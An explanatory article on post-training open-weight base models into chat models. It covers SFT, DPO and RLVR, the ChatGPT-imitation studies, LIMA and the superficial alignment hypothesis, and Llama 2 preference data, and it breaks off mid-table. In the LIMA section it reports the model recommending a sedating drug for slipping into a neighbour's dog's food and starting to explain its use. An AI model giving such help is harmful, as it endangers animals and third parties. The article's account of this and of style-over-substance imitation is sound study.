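# Turning open-weight base models into chat models: how the origin of the training data affects the result

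## How a base model becomes a chat model, and where the training data can come from

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Its developers train it on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from the web, books and program code, adjusting its parameters until it predicts each next token well. Some companies publish the parameters, and anyone can download such an open-weight model and train it further. Many people have done so with Meta's Llama series, first released in 2023, and with Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. All the training that turns a base model into a chat model is called post-training.

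Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, but it requires example answers for the model to imitate and judgments about which of two answers is better. This data can come from hired writers, a stronger language model, a weaker one, or the model being trained. The choice of source affects how well the finished assistant does tasks such as mathematics. It also affects what the assistant refuses, whether it admits ignorance, and how readily it agrees with a user who is wrong.

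*An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) shows what post-training changes by comparing how two models continued the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a base model with 405 billion parameters, gave the name George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory where Nathan Lambert worked on post-training, built the chat model Tülu 3 405B on that same base. Tülu replied in a full sentence, added the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped. Both models gave the correct name, but the base model was continuing a document, and a list of office-holders is a likely document. A base model can do worse with a direct question, because on many web pages the text after a question is another question.

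### The stages of post-training

Most recipes begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. One training example is a prompt with its answer. Lambert's specimen consists of a system message about being a helpful assistant, a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and a three-line poem. A chat template, which is a fixed pattern of special tokens, marks where the user's text ends and the assistant's begins. For one such example the loss, the number that training pushes down, is

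$$\ell_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta\left(a_t \mid x,\ a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for the prompt and $T$ for the length of the example answer in tokens. The answer's token at position $t$ is $a_t$, and the tokens before it are $a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}$. The probability that the model gives to $a_t$ is $\pi_\theta(\cdot)$. The sum includes only the answer's tokens, not the prompt's. The loss for a dataset is the sum of the losses of its examples.

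A token to which the model already gives probability 0.9 adds 0.105 to the loss, while one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The strongest corrections therefore come from words the model was unlikely to write, and an answer in an unfamiliar style changes the model more than one in its own style. The loss doesn't measure whether an answer is true, so training teaches the model to imitate a fluent error just as it would a correct answer.

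Preference training usually follows. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old. One answer describes the Apollo program and the collection of samples, while the other describes people who built a special rocket, walked around and came home safely. Most judges would choose the second, though nothing in the first is false. Lambert's *Post-training Tutorial* uses a cruder pair, in which one answer is a haiku about AI and the other is a refusal to write one. Such pairs teach a model when to comply, but would teach it to decline if the labels were reversed.

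The older way of using such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, and then push the chat model towards high-scoring answers while a penalty holds it near its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. They started from the same objective, reward minus $\beta$ times the distance from a frozen reference model, which has an exact solution:

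$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right)$$

The reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is $r(x,y)$, and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would be very expensive, because it sums over every possible answer. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it drops out when one subtracts the reward of one answer from the reward of another. And a difference is all that the usual model of preferences needs, since that model (the Bradley-Terry model) makes the chance that one answer beats another a function of the gap between their rewards. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), shown here for one pair:

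$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_w - \rho_l)\big), \qquad \rho_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

The chosen answer is $y_w$ (for "winner") and the rejected one is $y_l$ ("loser"). $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally of the model as it stood after SFT. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. The fraction divides the probability of a whole answer under $\pi_\theta$ by its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Its logarithm is the log-ratio, written $\rho_w$ for the chosen answer and $\rho_l$ for the rejected one.

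Take $\beta = 0.1$. At the first step the model and its frozen reference copy are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. Suppose that after some training the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2, making it about 7.4 times as probable as before, and the rejected answer has a log-ratio of −3, making it about a twentieth as probable. The margin is then $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, and the loss has fallen to $-\log \sigma(0.5) = 0.474$. These log-ratios are for entire answers, so in a hundred-token answer, +2 is an average rise of only about 2% in the probability of each token. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same shifts would give a margin of 2.5 and a loss of 0.079, which further shifts could lower only slightly. This is why a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference.

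The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −3 and −8 give the same margin of 0.5 and the same loss of 0.474, although the model has become less likely to write either answer. The formula requires only that the chosen answer be labelled better than the rejected one, not that it be good, which matters a great deal when the answers come from weak models. Rafailov and colleagues also derived the weight each pair gets in the gradient, which is $\sigma$ applied to the rejected answer's implicit reward minus the chosen answer's. This weight is 0.5 before training and 0.378 in the worked example, and it approaches 1 for pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round. A mislabelled pair therefore gets heavy weight for as long as the model ranks the better answer higher.

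Many recipes end with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from Ai2's work on Tülu 3. Each training example is a mathematics problem with its known result or a programming task with a set of tests, with no written response for the model to imitate. The model writes several attempts, a program checks each one, and training raises the probability of attempts that pass. The people who assemble the data choose the problems and the checks, and the model itself writes the attempts it learns from.

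### Four questions about origin

OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, is a convenient first example because its developers recorded where its training data came from. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, whom they call labelers, and gave them more than one role.

| Stage of InstructGPT | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the answers | Who judged |
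|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, about 13,000 prompts | Customers and labelers | Labelers | Nobody; the answers served as models to copy |
| Reward model, 33,000 prompts | Customers and labelers | OpenAI's own models, mostly after SFT | Labelers |
| Reinforcement learning, 31,000 prompts | Customers | The model in training | The reward model |

The first thing to check about any dataset is who wrote its prompts, because the prompts determine which skills the model practices. A set heavy in school arithmetic will produce a different model from one heavy in creative writing, even if the same writer answers both. OpenAI's labelers had to write the earliest prompts themselves because customers of the original GPT-3 rarely sent it instructions. Developers now often have a language model write new prompts from a handful of seed examples.

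Models have largely replaced people as the writers of answers for SFT. According to Lambert's *Lecture 7*, this became practical only with models of the GPT-4 class, because GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were too unreliable to generate or supervise data. Datasets have grown as a result. Stanford's Alpaca, from 2023, had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 collection of reasoning examples, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens.

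Whether people or models should judge the answers is a separate and less settled question. Lambert puts the price of one human preference at between one and ten dollars or more, against less than a cent for a verdict from an LLM judge, a language model that rates answers in place of a person. He also reports a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while a model's labels are consistent but carry the same bias into every pair. As a dataset grows, the noise averages out but the shared bias remains, and the student model learns it. Human judges have biases too. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fitted GPT-3 to the preferences of their labelers and researchers, a mainly English-speaking group, and that most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each because of cost.

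The fourth question is how the writer of the training data relates to the student, the model being trained. The writer may be stronger than the student, weaker, a member of the same model family, or the student itself. Most people now use "distillation" to mean training on a stronger model's output. In the older, narrower technical sense, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which provide more information than the single token the teacher wrote. This version ordinarily requires the teacher and student to divide text into the same tokens, so it is easiest within one model family.

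The origins of the base model and the training data can also affect which legal terms apply to a chat model. According to its model card, Ai2's *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 405B* was trained on a mix of public, synthetic and human-created datasets and is covered by Meta's Llama 3.1 Community License, so the base model's terms carried over to the chat model. If the training data includes answers from another company's model, that company's terms of use can apply too.

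### On-policy and off-policy data

In reinforcement learning, a model that chooses actions is called a policy. On-policy data are answers written by the model being trained, and off-policy data are answers written by a person or another model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) organise the field around this distinction in *Large Language Model Post-Training*. SFT on a teacher's answers is off-policy, while RLVR is on-policy because the model learns from attempts it has just made.

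Off-policy answers can show a model something it would almost never produce unaided, such as a proof technique or a polite refusal. But in SFT the model predicts each token after a flawless beginning that someone else wrote. In use, it has to continue from its own beginning, mistakes included, and it may never have been trained to recover from them. On-policy training uses the model's own attempts, so it covers the situations the model actually gets into. However, if none of the attempts at a problem succeeds, a checker that awards only pass or fail gives the model nothing to learn from.

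Preference pairs can contain the model's own answers or those of other models. Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO for pairs written by the reference model and labelled by people. They knew that developers would rather reuse public datasets of other models' answers, and for that case they recommended first training the model on the chosen answers, so that the reference model's output would be closer to the text in the pairs. Much of the later work on open models departs from the original design by using pairs written by other models.

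Developers commonly use the term "on-policy" more loosely than its definition, applying it to a preference set if the SFT version of their model wrote the answers, even though the model starts to differ from that version as soon as training begins. Zhao and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which text from an earlier version of the model is off-policy. They also distinguish on-policy and off-policy data from online and offline training. In offline training the dataset is fixed in advance, while in online training it keeps growing during the run.

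### How developers measure the result

Five tests appear often in the literature. MMLU measures knowledge with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school level to professional examinations. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. IFEval measures whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as answering in exactly three sentences. AlpacaEval uses an LLM judge to compare a model's answers with those of a reference model and reports how often the model wins. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions in eight categories, and an LLM judge, originally GPT-4, scores each answer from 1 to 10.

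The stages of post-training change these scores by very different amounts. In *From Base to Reasoning Model*, Shamane Siri, working for the company Pluralis, took the base version of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, through a full post-training recipe and tested it after every stage. The training ran on one machine with eight graphics processors. Siri added mid-training before SFT, which is a long run of further text prediction on mathematics, code and reasoning.

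| Llama 3.2 1B after | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No post-training | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Mid-training | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| SFT | 0.36–0.37 | 0.46–0.52 |
| Preference training | 0.37 | 0.55–0.61 |
| RLVR on mathematics | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The scores are approximate shares of correct answers, with a range where Siri gives more than one figure. SFT taught the model to follow instructions but barely changed its arithmetic. RLVR improved the arithmetic and had little effect on instruction-following. Preference training raised the IFEval score above the 0.47 that Siri measured for Meta's own chat version of the model. However, DPO-type training must keep the reference copy in memory, so Siri had to drop the long examples from the preference data. Many of the remaining short examples involved format-following, so some of the improvement probably came from the selection of data rather than the method.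 No stage had much effect on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

Results like the last one support the view that post-training mostly draws out what a base model already contains. Lambert holds a version of this view, which he calls the elicitation theory, and says that the base model limits how good the chat model can become. If he is right, the origin of the training answers should affect how the chat model answers more than what it knows. It is less clear whether the jump in arithmetic under RLVR comes from a hidden ability or a new one, and Lambert treats that question as open for reinforcement learning at large scale.

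Chat scores need more caution than the other measures, because the judges on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench respond to style as well as content. LLM judges tend to give higher scores to longer answers, and Lambert cites research in which they also gave higher scores to their own text. A student model that has learned to write like GPT-4 may therefore score higher with a GPT-4 judge just because its answers resemble GPT-4's. People who vote on chatbots' answers also reward length and tidy formatting. According to Lambert, preference training has its strongest influence on style and chat evaluations, and adds less to the skills that SFT has built. If a developer reports a higher AlpacaEval score but unchanged GSM8K and MMLU scores, the model may be better at conversation, or it may only be writing longer answers. Later versions of AlpacaEval correct for length, but not for other features of style.

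### Recipes in 2026

The leading laboratories no longer use the InstructGPT recipe in its original form. Lambert and his former Ai2 colleague Timbers discuss what replaced it in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, from the summer of 2026. Open recipes of 2024 settled on SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025, made reinforcement learning on checkable problems the main part of post-training and reduced SFT largely to preparation for it. Human-written demonstrations have become rare in published recipes, but Lambert guesses that some human preference data is still used.

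In 2026 several developers began to train a separate specialist model for each domain and then merge the specialists into one model. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash used about six specialists, while DeepSeek V4, released in April, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June, each used more than ten. All three were merged by multi-teacher distillation, in which the student model generates text and the specialists score it. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft instead trained a single model on the written reasoning of three specialists before a last round of reinforcement learning. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used no specialists and went from SFT to one joint run of reinforcement learning across its domains. When developers do use specialists, much of the final model's training signal comes from models that share its base.

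DPO has dropped out of most leading recipes, and Lambert's hypothesis is that the origin of the SFT data explains why. Ai2 trained its Olmo 3 models, from late 2025, largely on answers from Qwen and DeepSeek models. Lambert suggests that SFT on answers so unlike what the base model would write leaves flaws that DPO then corrects. A laboratory that generates SFT data with close relatives of the model would have fewer flaws to correct. Timbers suspects that fashion explains part of the change, noting that Nvidia saw large gains from an old-style RLHF stage in Nemotron 3 Super. Lambert still expects DPO to be worth the modest resources it takes for a small team that starts from a base model and answers produced by others.

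## LLaMA models trained to imitate ChatGPT

Training open models on answers from closed ones became common in the spring of 2023. Meta had released the LLaMA base models to researchers that February, in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. OpenAI's models already followed instructions well, and anyone could buy their answers through an API, which lets a program send prompts and collect replies. University groups soon began training LLaMA models on those answers.

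### Alpaca and Vicuna

Stanford researchers released *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) on 13 March. They started from 175 pairs of instructions and answers that people had written for an earlier project, Self-Instruct. They showed some of these pairs to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, and had it write new, similar instructions and answer them. This produced 52,000 examples for less than $500. Supervised fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA then took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100. Apart from the seed pairs, one model wrote both the prompts and the answers, and the training had no preference stage.

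In a blind test, five of the student authors compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The result surprised the Stanford group, which warned that the test was limited in scale and diversity. The group also found that Alpaca, like text-davinci-003, wrote shorter answers than ChatGPT, and that it often invented facts, even compared with text-davinci-003. In one example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the city lost that status in 1974. The group restricted Alpaca to academic research, partly because Meta's licence ruled out commercial use and OpenAI's terms prohibited developing competing models. The public demo soon went offline because of hosting costs and weak content filters.

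Students and professors at Berkeley and several other universities followed with Vicuna on 30 March. They took their data from a different source, using about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT (LMSYS, *Vicuna*, 2023). Real users had written the prompts, and many of the conversations had several turns. Training the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on them cost about $300.

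LMSYS used GPT-4 to write 80 test questions and mark the answers out of 10. Vicuna's total was 638 points against ChatGPT's 693, or 92%, and the announcement's title claimed "90%* ChatGPT Quality". The asterisk led to a note calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The marks depended heavily on the opponent, since Vicuna received 704 points when GPT-4 compared it with Alpaca. Scoring 92% of ChatGPT's total also doesn't mean that Vicuna could do 92% of what ChatGPT could. LMSYS reported that Vicuna was poor at reasoning and mathematics, and that GPT-4 was not very good at judging answers in mathematics and programming.

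### Style without substance

Claims of near parity spread quickly, and some commentators concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley tested this idea more rigorously in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) to imitate ChatGPT, using between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of its output.

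"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" introduces two datasets of ChatGPT output. The broad one, ShareGPT-Mix, combines about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations with 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research corpus and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on public Discord servers. The narrow one, NQ-Synthetic, was modeled on a single test, Natural Questions, which asks for facts that can be found in Wikipedia. ChatGPT was given ten real question-and-answer pairs and wrote 6,000 more in the same form. In a typical pair, the question is when the first Harry Potter film came out and the answer is just the year.

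About 70 crowd workers then compared the broad imitators with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. They rated about 70% of the imitation outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The accuracy scores on Natural Questions looked very different:

| Base model | No imitation data | Broad data | Data written for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
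| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on broad imitation data made both LLaMA models worse, while training on narrow data closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger LLaMA and ChatGPT. The models trained on broad data also did no better than their base models on MMLU or on HumanEval, a programming test, regardless of how much imitation data they were trained on.

Some of the fall from 20 to 15 may be due to the form of the answers rather than forgotten facts. Natural Questions counts exact matches, so a model that has learned to reply in friendly paragraphs can lose points for a correct answer. Gudibande and colleagues suspected a conflict between conversational training data and the format of the benchmarks. The same reasoning applies to the gain from narrow data. Six thousand question pairs can hardly have contained most of the facts in the test, so the models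 probably learned largely to give short answers from what they had read in pretraining.

To find out why the raters had scored the imitation models so generously, the researchers measured how closely the models' answers resembled ChatGPT's. They used the similarity between two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt as a practical upper limit.

| Similarity to a ChatGPT answer | LLaMA, untrained | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
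|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

By the end of training, the imitators matched ChatGPT's use of lists almost as closely as ChatGPT's own answers matched each other. They had fully adopted its confident tone after the first 20 million tokens. In one example from the paper, both models explained how actor-critic improves on REINFORCE, another reinforcement learning method. Both gave an introductory paragraph, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the imitator's list was wrong throughout. Crowd workers who don't know the subject can judge little except the form of such answers, and the researchers had already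 removed programming questions because these workers could not check them reliably. Using GPT-4 as the judge produced the same trends, so it did not expose the problem either.

Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft found a similar split when they retested Vicuna for *Orca* (June 2023). GPT-4 rated Vicuna at 92% of ChatGPT's quality, but Vicuna reached 64% of ChatGPT's performance on professional and academic exams with known answers, and only 48% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

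### Harmlessness inherited from the teacher

Imitating ChatGPT's style can still be useful, because that style included refusals. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid toxic language and turn down questionable requests. Gudibande and colleagues tested their imitators on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw offensive continuations from language models. The imitators' outputs were much less toxic than those of the base models, and toxicity fell further with more imitation data. The imitators had picked up ChatGPT's way of declining, along with its lists and summaries, without anyone writing safety examples for them.

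How much harmlessness a student model inherits depends on who answered the prompts in its training data. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a comparison of instruction datasets, includes toxicity results for 14 demographic groups. LLaMA models without fine-tuning produced toxic text in 83% to 86% of cases. Models trained on ShareGPT conversations did so in 0.1% to 5.5%, while Alpaca's data only brought the rate down to about 60%. When GPT-4 instead of text-davinci-003 answered the same Alpaca prompts, the rate was 1.2%, so the difference must come from the answers. But the prompts matter too. A model trained on Code-Alpaca, a set of programming examples made in the same way as Alpaca's, had a rate of 92%. Data written by people can also lower toxicity, as a model trained on conversations written by Open Assistant volunteers had a rate of 5.2%.

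### The base model as a ceiling

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the main weakness of open models in 2023 was their base models. Larger base models got better verdicts from raters and higher benchmark scores, while adding imitation data soon stopped improving either. They argued that ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than LLaMA, and that an imitation dataset a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data could not make up the difference. Matching ChatGPT in every area would take an enormous and far more varied collection of its answers. They advised open developers to focus on improving base models, but thought imitation was a good way to avoid paying for human-written examples when the base model is already strong.

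They also warned that imitating a much stronger model could do harm. If a teacher's answer contains a fact the student never learned, such as a name or date, the student can lower its training loss only by making that name or date more likely. Over many such examples, it may learn to produce a plausible name or date whenever someone asks for one. The argument goes back to John Schulman, then at OpenAI. It is consistent with the imitators' confident but wrong answers, although this experiment did not test it separately.

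Several caveats limit the conclusion. Nobody outside OpenAI knew what ChatGPT's training data contained, and it may have included some of the test questions, which would exaggerate the gap. The group used only supervised fine-tuning and did not try having ChatGPT judge the student's own answers, as later developers did with other AI judges. They collected data in simple ways and left open whether choosing prompts more carefully would work better. They also used size as a stand-in for the quality of a base model, although better pretraining data can improve a model of a given size. Their own table shows a partial exception to the rule, in which the right examples helped more on one well-defined task than nearly doubling the number of parameters. The 7B model trained on narrow data scored 22 on Natural Questions, while the 13B model without imitation training scored 20.

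Orca was Microsoft's direct reply. Mukherjee and colleagues accepted that broad imitation needed much larger and more varied data, so they drew 5 million prompts from the FLAN collection of public language tasks. ChatGPT answered all of them, and GPT-4 answered 1 million. Most of the prompts carried an instruction, such as to think step by step and justify each step, or to explain as if to a five-year-old. Orca could therefore learn from how the teacher reached an answer as well as from the answer itself. With 13 billion parameters, the same size as Vicuna, Orca more than doubled Vicuna's score on BIG-Bench Hard and matched ChatGPT's. On examinations, it scored a few points below ChatGPT and further below GPT-4.

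The limit that Gudibande's group found at 13 billion parameters was therefore partly due to their data. Orca doesn't show which of its changes mattered most, since it used more prompts, harder prompts, longer answers and a second teacher all at once. Later distilled reasoning models closed much of the remaining gap on mathematics, also by training on the teacher's step-by-step working.

### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

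In the same month as the Berkeley test, a group led from Meta instead tested how little data would be enough. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained the largest LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples, almost all written by people. They took 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow and 150 stories from a Reddit writing forum, wrote 200 more examples themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They chose prompts on many subjects but wanted all the answers to sound like a helpful assistant, so they discarded Stack Exchange answers that were short, written in the first person or poorly rated.

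Human raters compared LIMA with five other models on 300 prompts. They judged its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Google Bard's in 58% and text-davinci-003's in 65%. The fifth comparison is the most relevant to the origin of data because both models were built on the 65B LLaMA. Zhou and colleagues had trained the other model on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, and raters tended to prefer LIMA, which was trained on a fiftieth as many.

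Smaller experiments with the 7B LLaMA helped to explain this. With 2,000 training examples from Stack Exchange, filtering for quality and style raised the average score given by ChatGPT by half a point on a six-point scale. Varied Stack Exchange questions gave better results than wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all how-to questions. Using up to sixteen times as many filtered examples brought no improvement. In another test, adding 30 multi-turn conversations to LIMA's 1,000 single exchanges raised the share of excellent replies in live chats from 45% to 76%.

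They used these results to argue for the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which is that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment (roughly, post-training) teaches it which of the many formats it has already seen to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. The hypothesis is close to the elicitation theory that Lambert later defended, and to the Berkeley group's view that fine-tuning is a light method for drawing out what a model already knows.

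LIMA's evidence rested on preferences between answers rather than tests with known solutions, a weakness the imitation study had just exposed. LIMA also had little safety training, as only 13 of its 1,000 training examples showed a full or partial refusal. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but when someone wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to quiet it, LIMA recommended a sedating drug and began to explain how to give it. The group acknowledged that LIMA was less robust than commercial products and that writing such training examples takes effort that is hard to scale up.

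### Later tests of the hypothesis

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked problems from GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the arithmetic copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to those problems using LIMA's own judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA copy in 84.4% of cases and the arithmetic copy in 0.24%, rewarding chatty explanations even when the results were wrong.

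They also sorted the errors by type as the training set grew. Formatting mistakes had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning mistakes kept falling past 1,000 examples, up to the full set of 7,500, and accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples. Raghavendra and colleagues called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model with 1 billion parameters. A little supervised fine-tuning was enough to teach the form of an answer, while reasoning improved during the reinforcement learning that followed. Siri's small Llama had shown much the same pattern on GSM8K.

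Another approach is to allow only a shallow change to the model and measure how much of the chat model's behaviour it reproduces. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) froze all of Llama 2 except its last layer, which converts the model's internal state into scores for the next token. They trained that layer to reproduce the token probabilities of Meta's own chat version. This reduced toxic and harmful answers to zero, the same as in the full chat model. It recovered on average 78% of the chat model's gain in truthfulness but only 58% of its gain in mathematics. In one example, the modified model worked through a bakery bill step by step and correctly found the three amounts, $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The chat model found the same amounts and gave the correct total of $694.

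The result suggests why student models pick up harmlessness so easily from their teachers. The chat model differed most from the base model in the first ten or so tokens of an answer, where a refusal normally begins, and the last layer could learn nearly all of that difference. But a student still needs examples of refusals. When Chen and colleagues trained the 7B Llama 2 on LIMA's data, its toxicity score rose from 0.77 to 0.86, presumably because it had become more likely to follow instructions and the 13 refusals in the data were too few to counter that.

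These studies define "superficial" differently, as a small number of examples or as a change to one layer. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a common measure, the length of the shortest program that makes a given model perform a task well enough:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta \,\}$$

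Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the score to reach and $\theta$ the model's parameters. $P_\theta$ is the program $P$ running with free access to those parameters, and $\mathrm{len}(P)$ is its length in bits. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or a small addition to the weights. Text is measured by its length after the model compresses it, so examples to which the model already assigns high probability add very few bits. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that with a pretrained model, short programs are enough for many tasks that would otherwise need long ones.

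For some tasks, the programs were very short. Without adaptation, the three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs added little. Vergara-Browne and colleagues consider this consistent with the finding that more examples keep helping, because the last few points of accuracy may need far more information than the first fifty points. They also reject the last-layer test as a measure of superficiality, because training only that layer produced programs that were neither short nor accurate.

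Their results for finished chat models fit the hypothesis less closely. The best program they found for the base version of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, reached 58.4% on GSM8K and took up about 6 gigabytes. The post-trained version reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte hardly changed its score. Post-training made good performance much easier to reach, but it also raised the best score by 24 points. Part of that rise may have occurred because the developers used GSM8K's training problems in post-training. A shorter or better program for the base model may also exist, because the method can only give an upper bound on the length. The definition also sets no limit on how long a "short" program may be, so the hypothesis is a matter of degree and no single result could refute it.

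Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared the answers of six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions with the results of linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. The probes could distinguish German texts written by people from those written by AI well, but the models' own answers could not and often ranked them the wrong way round. On average, post-training made these answers worse. It improved answers about whether statements containing a negation were true. The probes scored at or near the maximum on this task in every model, but several base models did not use this information in their answers, while their post-trained versions did.

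Both results fit the idea that post-training mainly changes how a model uses what it already represents. They count against the idea that the change is only at the surface, because in the two models whose developers had published intermediate versions, Laubrock traced the change on authorship to supervised fine-tuning and to the early layers. He also added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to a fine-tuning set. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but were reversed on chat messages.

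## Human preference data: Llama 2-Chat and Nemotron 70B

The ChatGPT imitators learned from example answers alone, and most of those answers came from another company's model. Meta and Nvidia also paid people to judge answers and used the judgments to train Llama models. Meta collected more than a million comparisons for Llama 2-Chat in 2023. A year later, Nvidia used about 10,000 pairs of answers, each rated by several people, to train Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct (Nemotron 70B).

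| | Llama 2-Chat | Nemotron 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Llama 2 base models | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, already a chat model |
| Who wrote the prompts | Contractors | Mostly ChatGPT users |
| Who wrote the judged answers | Successive versions of Llama 2-Chat | Mostly Nvidia's own models |
| Who judged | Contractors | Contractors |
| Human-judged pairs | 1,418,091 | 10,681 with ratings, 7,118 of them with a clear preference |

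### Why Meta stopped collecting example answers

For *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) began supervised fine-tuning with public instruction data. They found much of it too uniform and too poor for dialogue, so they set aside millions of examples and had contractors write both the prompts and the answers for new ones. One prompt asked for a poem to help memorise the first ten chemical elements, and the answer gave each element a line. Another asked for a brutal roast full of swearing, and the answer was a polite refusal. The smaller, better set gave clearly better results, and Meta stopped collecting at 27,540 examples. The team compared their experience to LIMA's, though LIMA had used only 1,000 examples.

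They stopped partly because, in a check of 180 examples, the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the contractors', so imitating the contractors further could teach it little. The quality of the writing also varied between contractors and between the vendors who supplied them. SFT teaches a model to reproduce the weak answers along with the good ones, so at best the model writes as well as the most skilled contractor.

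Comparisons are not limited by how well annotators write, because someone who could not write a good sonnet can often tell which of two is better. After a few thousand safety demonstrations, when the model's safe replies had become more detailed than the average contractor's, Meta switched to comparisons for safety too.

### A million comparisons in weekly batches

For each comparison, a contractor wrote a prompt and saw two answers from different variants of the model. The contractor had to choose one and say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons separately. For the safety set, contractors wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers and picked the safer answer.

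| Weekly batch | Comparisons | Average answer length in tokens |
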